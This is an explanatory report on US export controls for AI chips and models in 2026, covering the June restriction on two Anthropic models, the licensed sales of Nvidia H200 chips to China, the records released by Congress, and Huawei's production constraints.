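# Export controls on AI chips and models and the industry pushback against them in 2026

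## How American export controls reach AI chips and models

Export controls are legal limits on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to other countries or to foreign persons. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to restrict China's access to the most capable AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run large models. As of December 5, 2026, sellers still need a US license to send these chips to China, and Washington granted some licenses during 2026. Since November 19 the license requirement has also covered chips for data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The only known control on AI models is no longer in force. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and it lifted the restrictions on June 30,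 as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

No new American export control on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) became public between July 1 and December 5, 2026. The government may have imposed one without announcing it, because it can do so by letter to a single company. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, told The Information in October that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that Michael cited past limits on encryption exports as a precedent.

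### From the statute to the license

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018 authorizes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, to write and enforce the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which set out which goods, software and technology need a license before they go abroad. ECRA also exempts this work from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which ordinarily makes agencies take public comment before a rule binds anyone and lets companies challenge the rule in court. BIS can therefore put a rule into force and hear objections afterwards. The November rule on rented chips took effect the day it was published, with comments open until January 19, 2027, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The exemption helps explain why the industry resists export controls largely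 through lobbying and comment letters rather than lawsuits.

A shipment must first fall under the EAR, which covers almost anything that leaves the United States and almost anything of American origin, wherever it is. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is a harder case because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes its chips and many of them never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to a foreign-made item if the item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Nearly all advanced chip factories depend on American design software and production tools, so the rule covers nearly all advanced AI chips. BIS widened this family of rules in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). The version for advanced computing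 chips applies to shipments to any country, and the November 2026 rule did not change that, according to Morrison Foerster.

Next the seller classifies the item. Each entry on the Commerce Control List has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The chip disputes center on 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics, the A for equipment and components, and the remaining digits for the particular entry. Computers that contain such chips fall under 4A090. Other products that contain them fall under ".z" paragraphs in nine entries, which BIS listed individually in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) to replace a vaguer catch-all phrase. Goods that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labeled EAR99.

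The classification alone settles little. As BIS explains in its guidance on *Commerce Control List Classification*, the answer also depends on where the item is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it, and most American commercial exports need no license. For advanced AI chips, any of these can trigger the requirement:

- The destination. Sellers need a license for several groups of countries, among them Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. In November BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, the movement of chips to a buyer or country for which no license exists.
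- The recipient. A company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China counts as Chinese even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere. BIS confirmed this reading on May 31, 2026, for chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI350X, and officials then disputed whether there had ever been a gap to close, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).
- The use. Here the requirement turns on what the seller knows. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot escape by declining to ask.

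These requirements still apply after a chip's first sale. A Malaysian data center may need a separate American license to resell its servers within Malaysia, which is an in-country transfer, or to ship them to Vietnam, which is a reexport.

If an export needs a license, the exporter applies to BIS, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can also review the application. For AI chips, the applicant must attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract and state the order's total computing power. BIS generally limits the license to the quantity on that order, according to CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy of the regulations. A company therefore cannot get a license for a whole market and find customers later.

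BIS may approve the application, deny it or attach conditions, such as limits on who may use the chips. The decision depends largely on the review policy, the standard that the regulations set for each kind of application. Under a presumption of denial, an applicant has to show why its sale deserves an exception. Under case-by-case review, which BIS chose for the new control on data centers in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), there is no presumption either way. The same license requirement can therefore act as a ban or allow managed trade, depending on the review policy. A change in that policy made the 2026 licenses for chip exports to China possible.

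### Letters to one company, and exports that cross no border

BIS can require a license for an item that is not yet on the list by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The letter binds the company immediately, without a public rulemaking. Nvidia received one in August 2022 for its A100 and H100 chips, weeks before the first general chip controls. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judges that the June letter to Anthropic was probably another, though Commerce had not published the letter's legal basis. These letters appeal to the government because they are fast, but the company must comply before anyone outside the government has tested the facts or the reasoning.

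An export can also happen inside the United States. If an American firm releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in its own offices, the EAR treat the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Foreign persons include engineers on work visas, but not citizens or permanent residents. The rule matters especially to AI laboratories with many foreign researchers. Rozenshtein observes that a control on a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would not affect ordinary customers but could deny access to some of the staff who would have to repair the model.

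Export controls are less suited to use over a network, because a customer in Shanghai who rents chips in Malaysia, or types a question to a model in Virginia, receives no chip and no weights. The controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers of American online software. The November rule addresses this for chips by requiring a license for the chip itself when its seller or owner knows that it will serve a large Chinese customer remotely. Nobody has found an equally simple way to control remote use of models.

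### Measuring a chip

The EAR use a measure called total processing performance (TPP) to determine which chips are too powerful to sell freely. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest product counts. Multiplying by bit length makes different formats comparable, because a chip can usually process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers.

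Nvidia's H200, the chip in dispute for much of 2026, shows how this works. Nvidia advertises up to 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that equal zero. The regulations count dense calculations, without the shortcut, and these run at half the speed:

1,979 trillion operations per second × 8 bits = 15,832 TPP

With 16-bit numbers, the dense rate is about 989.5 trillion operations per second, and 989.5 × 16 again gives 15,832. The H200's TPP is therefore about 15,800, more than three times the main 3A090 threshold of 4,800. The same entry also includes a test based on performance relative to chip area, which stops manufacturers from avoiding the limit by using many small, dense chips. An exporter applying to ship 1,000 H200s would enter a total of about 15.8 million TPP on the form.

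TPP leaves out memory, which is a real weakness. The H200 has the same TPP as the older H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of fast memory to the H100's 80, and its memory is faster. When a model generates an answer, the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, so a buyer who wants to run models will pay for the larger, faster memory.

### From October 2022 to May 2025

BIS issued the first general controls on October 7, 2022. The rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, required licenses to send certain advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China. It also added a control on items for Chinese supercomputers. BIS cited China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", which makes civilian technology available to the armed forces.

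The original limit combined processing power with the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia lowered that speed and kept selling modified chips, the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and rewrote 3A090. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, half the threshold. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license too.

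On January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published a much broader plan, the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license for the top class of chips everywhere in the world, as a correction in the Federal Register (2025) restated that February. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners could buy almost freely, while countries under an arms embargo could expect refusal. Most countries fell in between, with a basic allowance of 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H200s, and more for data center operators that BIS approved. The rule also created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of certain closed models.

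Chipmakers and allied governments protested. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster describes uncertainty over which parts still applied, since some only codified older BIS guidance. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the earlier rule and also removed the entry for model weights.

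### The parties

BIS signs the rules but does not always write them. According to its own announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the National Security Council and the Treasury Department directed the work and wrote the text. That is an unusual thing for an agency to put in a press release, and it suggests that Commerce wanted some distance from the result. (The title reflects an executive order under which federal documents now use "super intelligence", or SI, for artificial intelligence.)

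In Congress, the sharpest complaints have been about enforcement. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that ECRA already gave his department clear authority to stop Chinese companies from training models on American chips overseas, and that the department had refused to use that authority. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026) appeared on November 16, a day after the date on BIS's announcement of a rule against this practice.

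Nvidia and its smaller competitor AMD have the most direct commercial stake, since each denied license is a lost sale. Nvidia has long argued that the controls hand the market in China to Chinese rivals such as Huawei. Cloud companies and data center operators buy the chips and rent them out, and the November rule now requires them to find out who ultimately owns their customers.

AI laboratories have reasons both to support and to oppose export controls. Their Chinese competitors are short of chips, and Anthropic in particular has argued for strict chip controls. But the same law can restrict the laboratories' own products, and in June Anthropic's models became the first AI models that the government used export controls to cut off access to.

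China, the main target of these rules, also regulates technology exports. On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they would ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, as Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Models with two trillion or more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, could face restrictions. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size. The draft covers the deployment of such models abroad but not access through application programming interfaces, which let outside software send requests to a model, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A foreign customer could still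 query a large Chinese model on servers in China, the kind of access that the American order cut off in June.

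## Licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China

At the start of 2025, the strongest AI chip Nvidia could sell in China without a license was the H20. By May 2026, the US government had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese companies, each with more than six times the H20's processing power. These chips required a license throughout this period, but the government had changed its standard for judging applications and begun charging for approval.

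### From the H20 to the H200

The license requirement imposed on the H20 in April 2025 left Nvidia with stock it could not sell, and the company took a charge of about $4.5 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied against the decision, and in July the company announced that officials had promised to grant licenses. In August President Trump said that Nvidia would give the US government 15% of its revenue from the H20 in China in exchange for the licenses, and that AMD would do the same for a comparable chip. Nvidia sold few H20s on these terms, largely because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying them.

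On December 8, 2025, Trump extended the idea to a far stronger chip, writing on Truth Social that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China in exchange for a 25% cut. The decision ended weeks of deliberation with his advisers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Trump said that he had told President Xi Jinping and that Xi had responded favorably. The offer also covered AMD's roughly equivalent MI325X.

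The administration argued that the chips on sale were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). This slightly overstated the gap, since the H200, released in 2023, was one generation behind Blackwell, Nvidia's main line at the time of the decision. Officials had reportedly also found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's best Blackwell system. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China (2025) questioned that comparison because Huawei gets its results by linking ever larger numbers of weaker chips. The CloudMatrix uses 384 chips, while the Nvidia system uses 72.

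### The January 2026 rule

BIS implemented the announcement on January 15, 2026, with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the rule, BIS reviews applications to ship certain chips from the United States to users in China or Macau case by case, rather than presuming denial. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

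The second limit partly makes up for the fact that TPP ignores memory. It caps memory bandwidth but not capacity, which the exporter only has to report. The H200 passes easily, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X only just passes, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, fails with a TPP of roughly 36,000. BIS evidently set the limits to allow the H200 and MI325X, with little room for more powerful chips.

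To get case-by-case review, the exporter must also certify that a set of conditions is met, or commit to certifying this before export. Otherwise, the presumption of denial applies.

To protect American buyers, sales to China must not delay any order from a customer in the United States or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users. The total computing power of a product exported to China and Macau also may not exceed 50% of what the maker has shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counted from the product's launch to the date of the application. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would therefore have a cap of zero. For all of the nearly 880,000 approved chips to fit under the cap, American customers would need to have received about 1.76 million of the same products.

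The testing condition requires an independent laboratory to examine every shipment before it leaves the country. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the work there and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. It can test a sample that it selects from each batch, and it confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters who use that laboratory then lose case-by-case review until they find another. The testing guards against a seller shipping a stronger chip than it declared, but it doesn't track where a chip goes afterwards.

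To screen customers, the exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence users, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, and that no such user will get remote access to them. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer checks its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list the intended remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The buyer may not pass on the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application unless BIS agrees.

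These detailed requirements, as written, cover more than most chip controls because they extend to the models developed on the hardware. But the exporter gets most of the information from the buyer. BIS promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but the rule doesn't require it to carry out any particular inspection.

According to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), the presumption of denial still applies to reexports and to shipments from abroad. BIS also kept it for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a Chinese cloud company could get H200s for Shanghai more easily than for its subsidiary in Malaysia.

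### How the government collects its 25%

The 25% is not in the January rule because the government collects the money through customs. On January 14, the day before the rule took effect, Trump signed a proclamation that put a 25% duty on advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president restrict imports for national security reasons. The duty has the same performance thresholds as the export rule, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). It applies to chips made abroad that pass through the United States on their way to foreign customers, as the data center company Introl explains in *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

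H200s for China therefore pass through the United States. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia imports them into the United States, where it owes the duty. The laboratory tests each batch before it leaves for China. Nvidia cannot ship the chips directly from Taiwan because the lenient review covers only exports from the United States.

The government likely chose this arrangement for a legal reason. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and ECRA forbids BIS to charge a fee for considering a license application, so the 15% share of H20 revenue was open to challenge on both grounds. An import duty avoids both problems, at least in form, although the government presumably cares about these imports only because the chips will soon be exported.

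Customs officers charge the 25% duty on the declared value of the import, which can be lower than the price a Chinese buyer finally pays, so the duty is not quite the share of sales that Trump announced.

### The records that Congress released

BIS keeps license applications confidential, but ECRA allows their release when secrecy would be against the national interest. On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish the applications that Nvidia and AMD filed for China. Its announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), calls this the most detailed public disclosure in the law's history.

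The companies had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips. As of May 11, 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about 26%, across 21 applications, as the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reported. The approvals dated from December 2025 onward. The committee drew attention to four of the buyers:

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of the total |
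|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All others | 607,868 | 69.1% |

The approvals came to more than 17 times the basic allowance that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have given a middle-tier country.

The records described the shipments as "approved, not shipped", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). In May, the market research firm TrendForce, citing Reuters, also reported that Nvidia had delivered no H200s, although Commerce had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, directly or through distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn. Tencent's figure is twice that limit, perhaps because the committee counted its subsidiaries together.

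The total of 879,868 is not final. In July, Reuters reported that a unit of ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that pleaded guilty in 2017 to breaking US export law, was among the latest to receive approval.

Two details in the records bear on how carefully BIS reviewed the applications. Every application listed the risk of diversion as "low". Nvidia's applications also named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman, the Florida Republican Brian Mast, called suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times had found that both had empty offices and links to companies under national security sanctions. Mast said "if BIS approved" sales to them, without claiming that it had, and the committee's announcement mentions only Nvidia's requests. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*, however, describes two companies with empty offices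 as cleared buyers. Neither Maginfra nor New Matrix answered CNBC's questions.

On the day of the release, The Information reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, had pressed his staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. Two of them said Kessler had in some cases told staff to approve exports over the objections of other departments. Stanciuc (2026) relays the report in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* without independent confirmation.

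The closest thing to a reply was a BIS spokesperson's statement to CNBC that licensing decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies". This is consistent with the report, since an agency can consult others and then overrule them. When the reviewing departments disagree about a license, the dispute goes to a committee whose chair, from Commerce, can decide against an objection. The objecting department can then appeal to a higher body. The alleged pressure on staff may therefore be more serious than the overruling. The report is weak evidence about the 21 applications that Congress published, because its sources are anonymous and the "recent months" before November that it describes fit poorly with records that stop in May.

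The spokesperson also told the Associated Press that BIS had kept Congress informed of both approvals and rejections, and that the January rule had added "significant additional national security-related requirements" for applicants. AMD replied that it complies with export law. Nvidia said that its review had taken more than half a year and that its "limited shipments" were legal and authorized.

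### What Nvidia earned

In May 2026 Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was zero. Shipments began after that, and six months later the company reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for one quarter.

In May, Nvidia had approvals but had made no deliveries, according to both the records and press reports. On July 14, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but that the number was "very few", according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. For the quarter ending July 26, Nvidia put H200 shipments to China-based customers at less than 1% of its data center revenue, which would be less than about $1 billion. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge related to the H200 in the first half of its fiscal year, and that Chinese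 restrictions had kept the company from selling everything its licenses covered.

The $2.4 billion came in the following quarter from Nvidia's Hopper data center chips, which include the H200. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave analysts the figure on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia had not disclosed the number of chips. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, a plausible price for an H200, the total would be between 80,000 and 96,000 chips, or roughly a tenth of the number approved by May. The duty on them would be about $600 million if Nvidia declared them at their full sale price, and less otherwise.

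On the same call, Kress said that Nvidia had stopped selling these chips to China. The company's $130 billion forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data center computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia still held valid approvals, so an American refusal does not explain the halt. Chips had been piling up in Hong Kong because Beijing held back import permits, and Congress was investigating the company. Harvey Jones, newly appointed as Nvidia's first chair, told analysts that the board recognized how much national security was changing the company's market.

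Huang's "zero" must also refer specifically to AI chips for data centers. Nvidia attributed about 9.5% of its third-quarter revenue, some $11 billion, to customers in China and Hong Kong, more than four times its licensed Hopper sales. The rest must have come from products that need no such license or from equipment that these customers use in other countries. Nvidia's critics worry about the second possibility. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, wrote that the company "did nothing to assuage growing concerns" about its sales to Asian data centers that serve Chinese AI laboratories.

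### The case for selling

The commercial argument was strongest in May 2025, when Huang told investors that China's AI market was worth $50 billion and was "effectively closed to US industry". It has weakened since, mainly because Nvidia has grown. NVIDIA (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $115.8 billion, of which the licensed sales were about 2%. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, called the H200 shipments "a rounding error". Nvidia will find it hard to argue that it needs the Chinese market to stay ahead when it can forecast record revenue without it. AMD may have more at stake. Its shares fell 7.7% on the day of the House release, compared with 3.3% for Nvidia, though the whole market was down.

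Supporters put more weight on keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's own software platform, and moving that work to another maker's chips takes time and money. Supporters argue that if Chinese developers keep using CUDA, Chinese models, tools and engineers will remain tied to an American supplier, and Huawei will have fewer customers to help it improve its own software. Lutnick made nearly the same argument for the H20 licenses in 2025, saying that he wanted Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Kessler used milder language in BIS's announcement of the H200 rule, saying that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

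Huang has centered his defense on this argument. In remarks prepared for House investigators on December 1, 2026, he said that restrictions could leave Huawei with a protected home market in which to build scale and standards. He compared this to the American failure in 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became a leading supplier. Two days later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He added that America should get the most advanced chips first and in greater numbers than any other country. The 50% cap already applies this principle to the H200.

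The dependence argument holds only if the supply of chips is steady, and it has not been. Between April 2025 and November 2026, Washington blocked sales of the H20 and then allowed them, and it approved sales of the H200, but Nvidia halted those shipments within months of starting them. A Chinese laboratory choosing software for the next five years has good reason to prepare for Huawei's chips whatever the current American policy is. Whether sales hold Huawei back also depends on Beijing, which can refuse the imports.

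A license also gives the US government some influence over the buyer. The government learns who wants the chips and who will use them remotely, and it can set conditions that it could never attach to Huawei chips or smuggled ones. Rasgon thought the approval of about one in four chips showed that the process was working. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had criticized Commerce for acting too slowly on a different Nvidia customer, saw no need to go further on the H200, telling CNBC on November 20 that "the proper chip restrictions are in place."

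### The case against

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes the sales under any conditions. "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China," he wrote in a policy statement on July 27. On this view, computing power is what Chinese laboratories lack most, so each shipment helps them train and run stronger models, largely regardless of which Chinese company receives the chips. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and would gain commercially if they stayed short of chips, which is a reason to look for support from people without that interest, such as several critics in and outside Congress.

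Mast belongs to the president's party and has opposed the sales since they were announced. In January, the White House AI adviser David Sacks attacked Mast's bill to let Congress block such exports. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported Mast's written reply, which said Sacks could advise the president to sell H200s if he wished, but "I advise the opposite." Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, said after the records came out that BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny".

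Meeks had also made a legal argument with Senator Elizabeth Warren soon after Trump's announcement. In *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*, they quote the Justice Department's description of the H200 as "integral to modern military applications" and say that licensing it would contradict the policy Congress wrote into ECRA. The quotation is awkward for the administration, which was telling the public that the chip was old enough to sell. Both descriptions can be accurate, though, because a chip may be a generation behind the best and still be far better than anything a Chinese buyer could otherwise get in quantity.

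The objection with the most evidence is that 31% of the approved chips are for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of companies it alleges have ties to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and said it raised doubts about whether Commerce had done any serious security review.

Two facts weaken the charge. Some of the buyers were added to the Pentagon's list only after BIS had approved their licenses, according to Bloomberg Law, although Tencent, the largest of the four, had been on it since January 2025. The list also does not prohibit exports; its main legal effect is to keep the companies out of Defense Department contracts. The January rule instead uses the EAR's definition of a "military end user", which a large internet company on the Pentagon's list may not meet. BIS may well have followed its rule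 correctly in approving Tencent. In that case, the critics' objection is to the rule itself, which let BIS license sales to companies that the Pentagon had publicly linked to the Chinese military.

The screening conditions are supposed to make up for this by keeping military users off the chips even when the buyer also does business with the armed forces. BIS would probably struggle to tell whether military users are being kept out, because the buyer checks its own customers and reports to the exporter, which reports to BIS, and American officials can visit a data center in China only if the Chinese government cooperates.

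## China's refusals and Huawei's replacement chips

Nvidia's main objection to export controls is that Chinese companies that cannot get American chips will buy Huawei's, and Huawei will use the revenue and experience to catch up. In May 2026 Jensen Huang told CNBC much of this had already happened. "We've really largely conceded that market to them," he said, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia says it has ‘largely conceded’ China’s AI chip market to Huawei*. He added that China's chip companies were doing well "because we've evacuated that market". eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that he blamed American export controls for the shift.

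Nvidia has clearly lost market share in China. The research firm Bernstein put its share of the country's AI chip market at 66% in 2024 and projected a fall to about 8% (Tech Newsday, *Nvidia says its China AI chip market share has dropped to zero*, 2026). Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that Nvidia still had 55% in 2025 (Kok, Yew and Ng, *Jensen Huang is back*, 2026). That is compatible with Huang's "zero" because he was referring to the spring of 2026. It is less clear that Washington caused the whole decline, or that Huawei can fill the gap.

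### What Beijing refused

In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had weakened to meet American limits. *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026) reports that few companies wanted the chip, because they thought it cost too much for its performance. Beijing had also been blocking sales of the H20 in practice since about August, soon after Washington agreed to license them.

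Chinese officials also resisted the H200. In early January 2026 they asked some technology companies to halt their orders, according to *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026). The next week, as BIS was issuing its rule to allow the sales, China's customs authorities told customs agents that the chip could not enter the country. Officials also summoned companies and told them not to buy it unless necessary. The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* quotes one person briefed on the matter as calling the wording "so severe that it is basically a ban for now". Chinese companies had already ordered more than two million H200s, nearly three times Nvidia's inventory.

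The officials gave no reasons. They may have wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers or to gain leverage in trade talks, or they may not have made up their minds. Their priorities became clearer in July, when they told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. They wanted the companies to use Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that analysts described this as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China kept self-sufficiency as its goal.

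The first Nvidia H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under case-by-case Chinese import licenses. The United States reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the power supply to run them, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* points out.

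*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November and that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The 600,000 figure comes from two anonymous people and is hard to reconcile with other evidence. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the "very few" chips Kessler described in July included those in Hong Kong. At $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would have brought in $15 billion, but Nvidia's licensed sales to China over the two latest quarters came to less than $3.4 billion. Nvidia may still have owned most of the stock, or the count may be too high.

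Chinese companies had American permission to buy H200s for most of 2026 and ordered far more than Nvidia could supply, but their own government kept most of the chips out. This is evidence against the claim that US policy alone closed the market. Nvidia's supporters can answer that Washington still withheld the better Blackwell chips, and that Beijing had learned from four years of American restrictions not to rely on American suppliers. The second point is plausible, but if Beijing now distrusts any American offer, looser controls will not restore Nvidia's old position.

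### What Chinese companies wanted

Chinese companies kept trying to buy from Nvidia. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, a workstation card that meets American export limits, at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Total orders from China passed six million, while Nvidia reportedly expected to make at most three million worldwide in 2027. One source said Nvidia had told partners to expect only 5% to 10% of what they requested.

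Six million probably overstates real demand, because buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need. But the RTX PRO 5500 performs about as well as the discontinued 6000D, which Chinese companies had avoided a year earlier. Kwon reports that the 6000D's price in China has since doubled. By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year before. These prices point to a severe shortage that Huawei has not relieved, contrary to eWeek's suggestion in May that Huawei's growing dominance was part of the reason H200 exports had stalled.

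### What limits Huawei's output

Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that Huawei acknowledged at its annual conference in September that supply could not keep up with demand. The company had recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT, the faster-memory version of its current AI chip, by 60%, citing a tight supply of components. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) also reports that leading Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek still train their models largely on Nvidia's chips, then use more domestic hardware to run them.

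Part of the problem is lithography, which uses light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet machines, which export controls have kept out of China. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, uses an older generation of machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer lines, which is slower, costlier and riskier. The research group Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-produced process at 113 million transistors per square millimeter. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips reaches about 224 million.

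Huawei can compensate for lower density with larger pieces of silicon, called dies, but then fewer of them work. Defects are spread roughly evenly over a wafer, so the yield, the share of dies without a fatal defect, falls exponentially with area:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

In Epoch AI's example, a process that yields 70% for a 137 mm² phone chip would yield only 12% for an 800 mm² die. Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, used two dies of about 665 mm² each, and the Ascend 950 uses two of about 400 mm². By the same formula, the smaller die would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%. The 70% is assumed, not measured at SMIC's factory, but the calculation shows why Huawei accepted a smaller chip with less processing power.

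High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips and placed beside the processor, is the tightest constraint in Epoch AI's analysis. The United States began restricting its sale to China in December 2024. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks in the months before the controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only just begun to produce HBM in quantity.

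Huawei makes the 950 in two versions because of this shortage. The 950PR uses slower, more plentiful memory and is designed for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt. The 950DT uses the scarce HBM and is designed for generating the answer, the stage where memory speed matters most.

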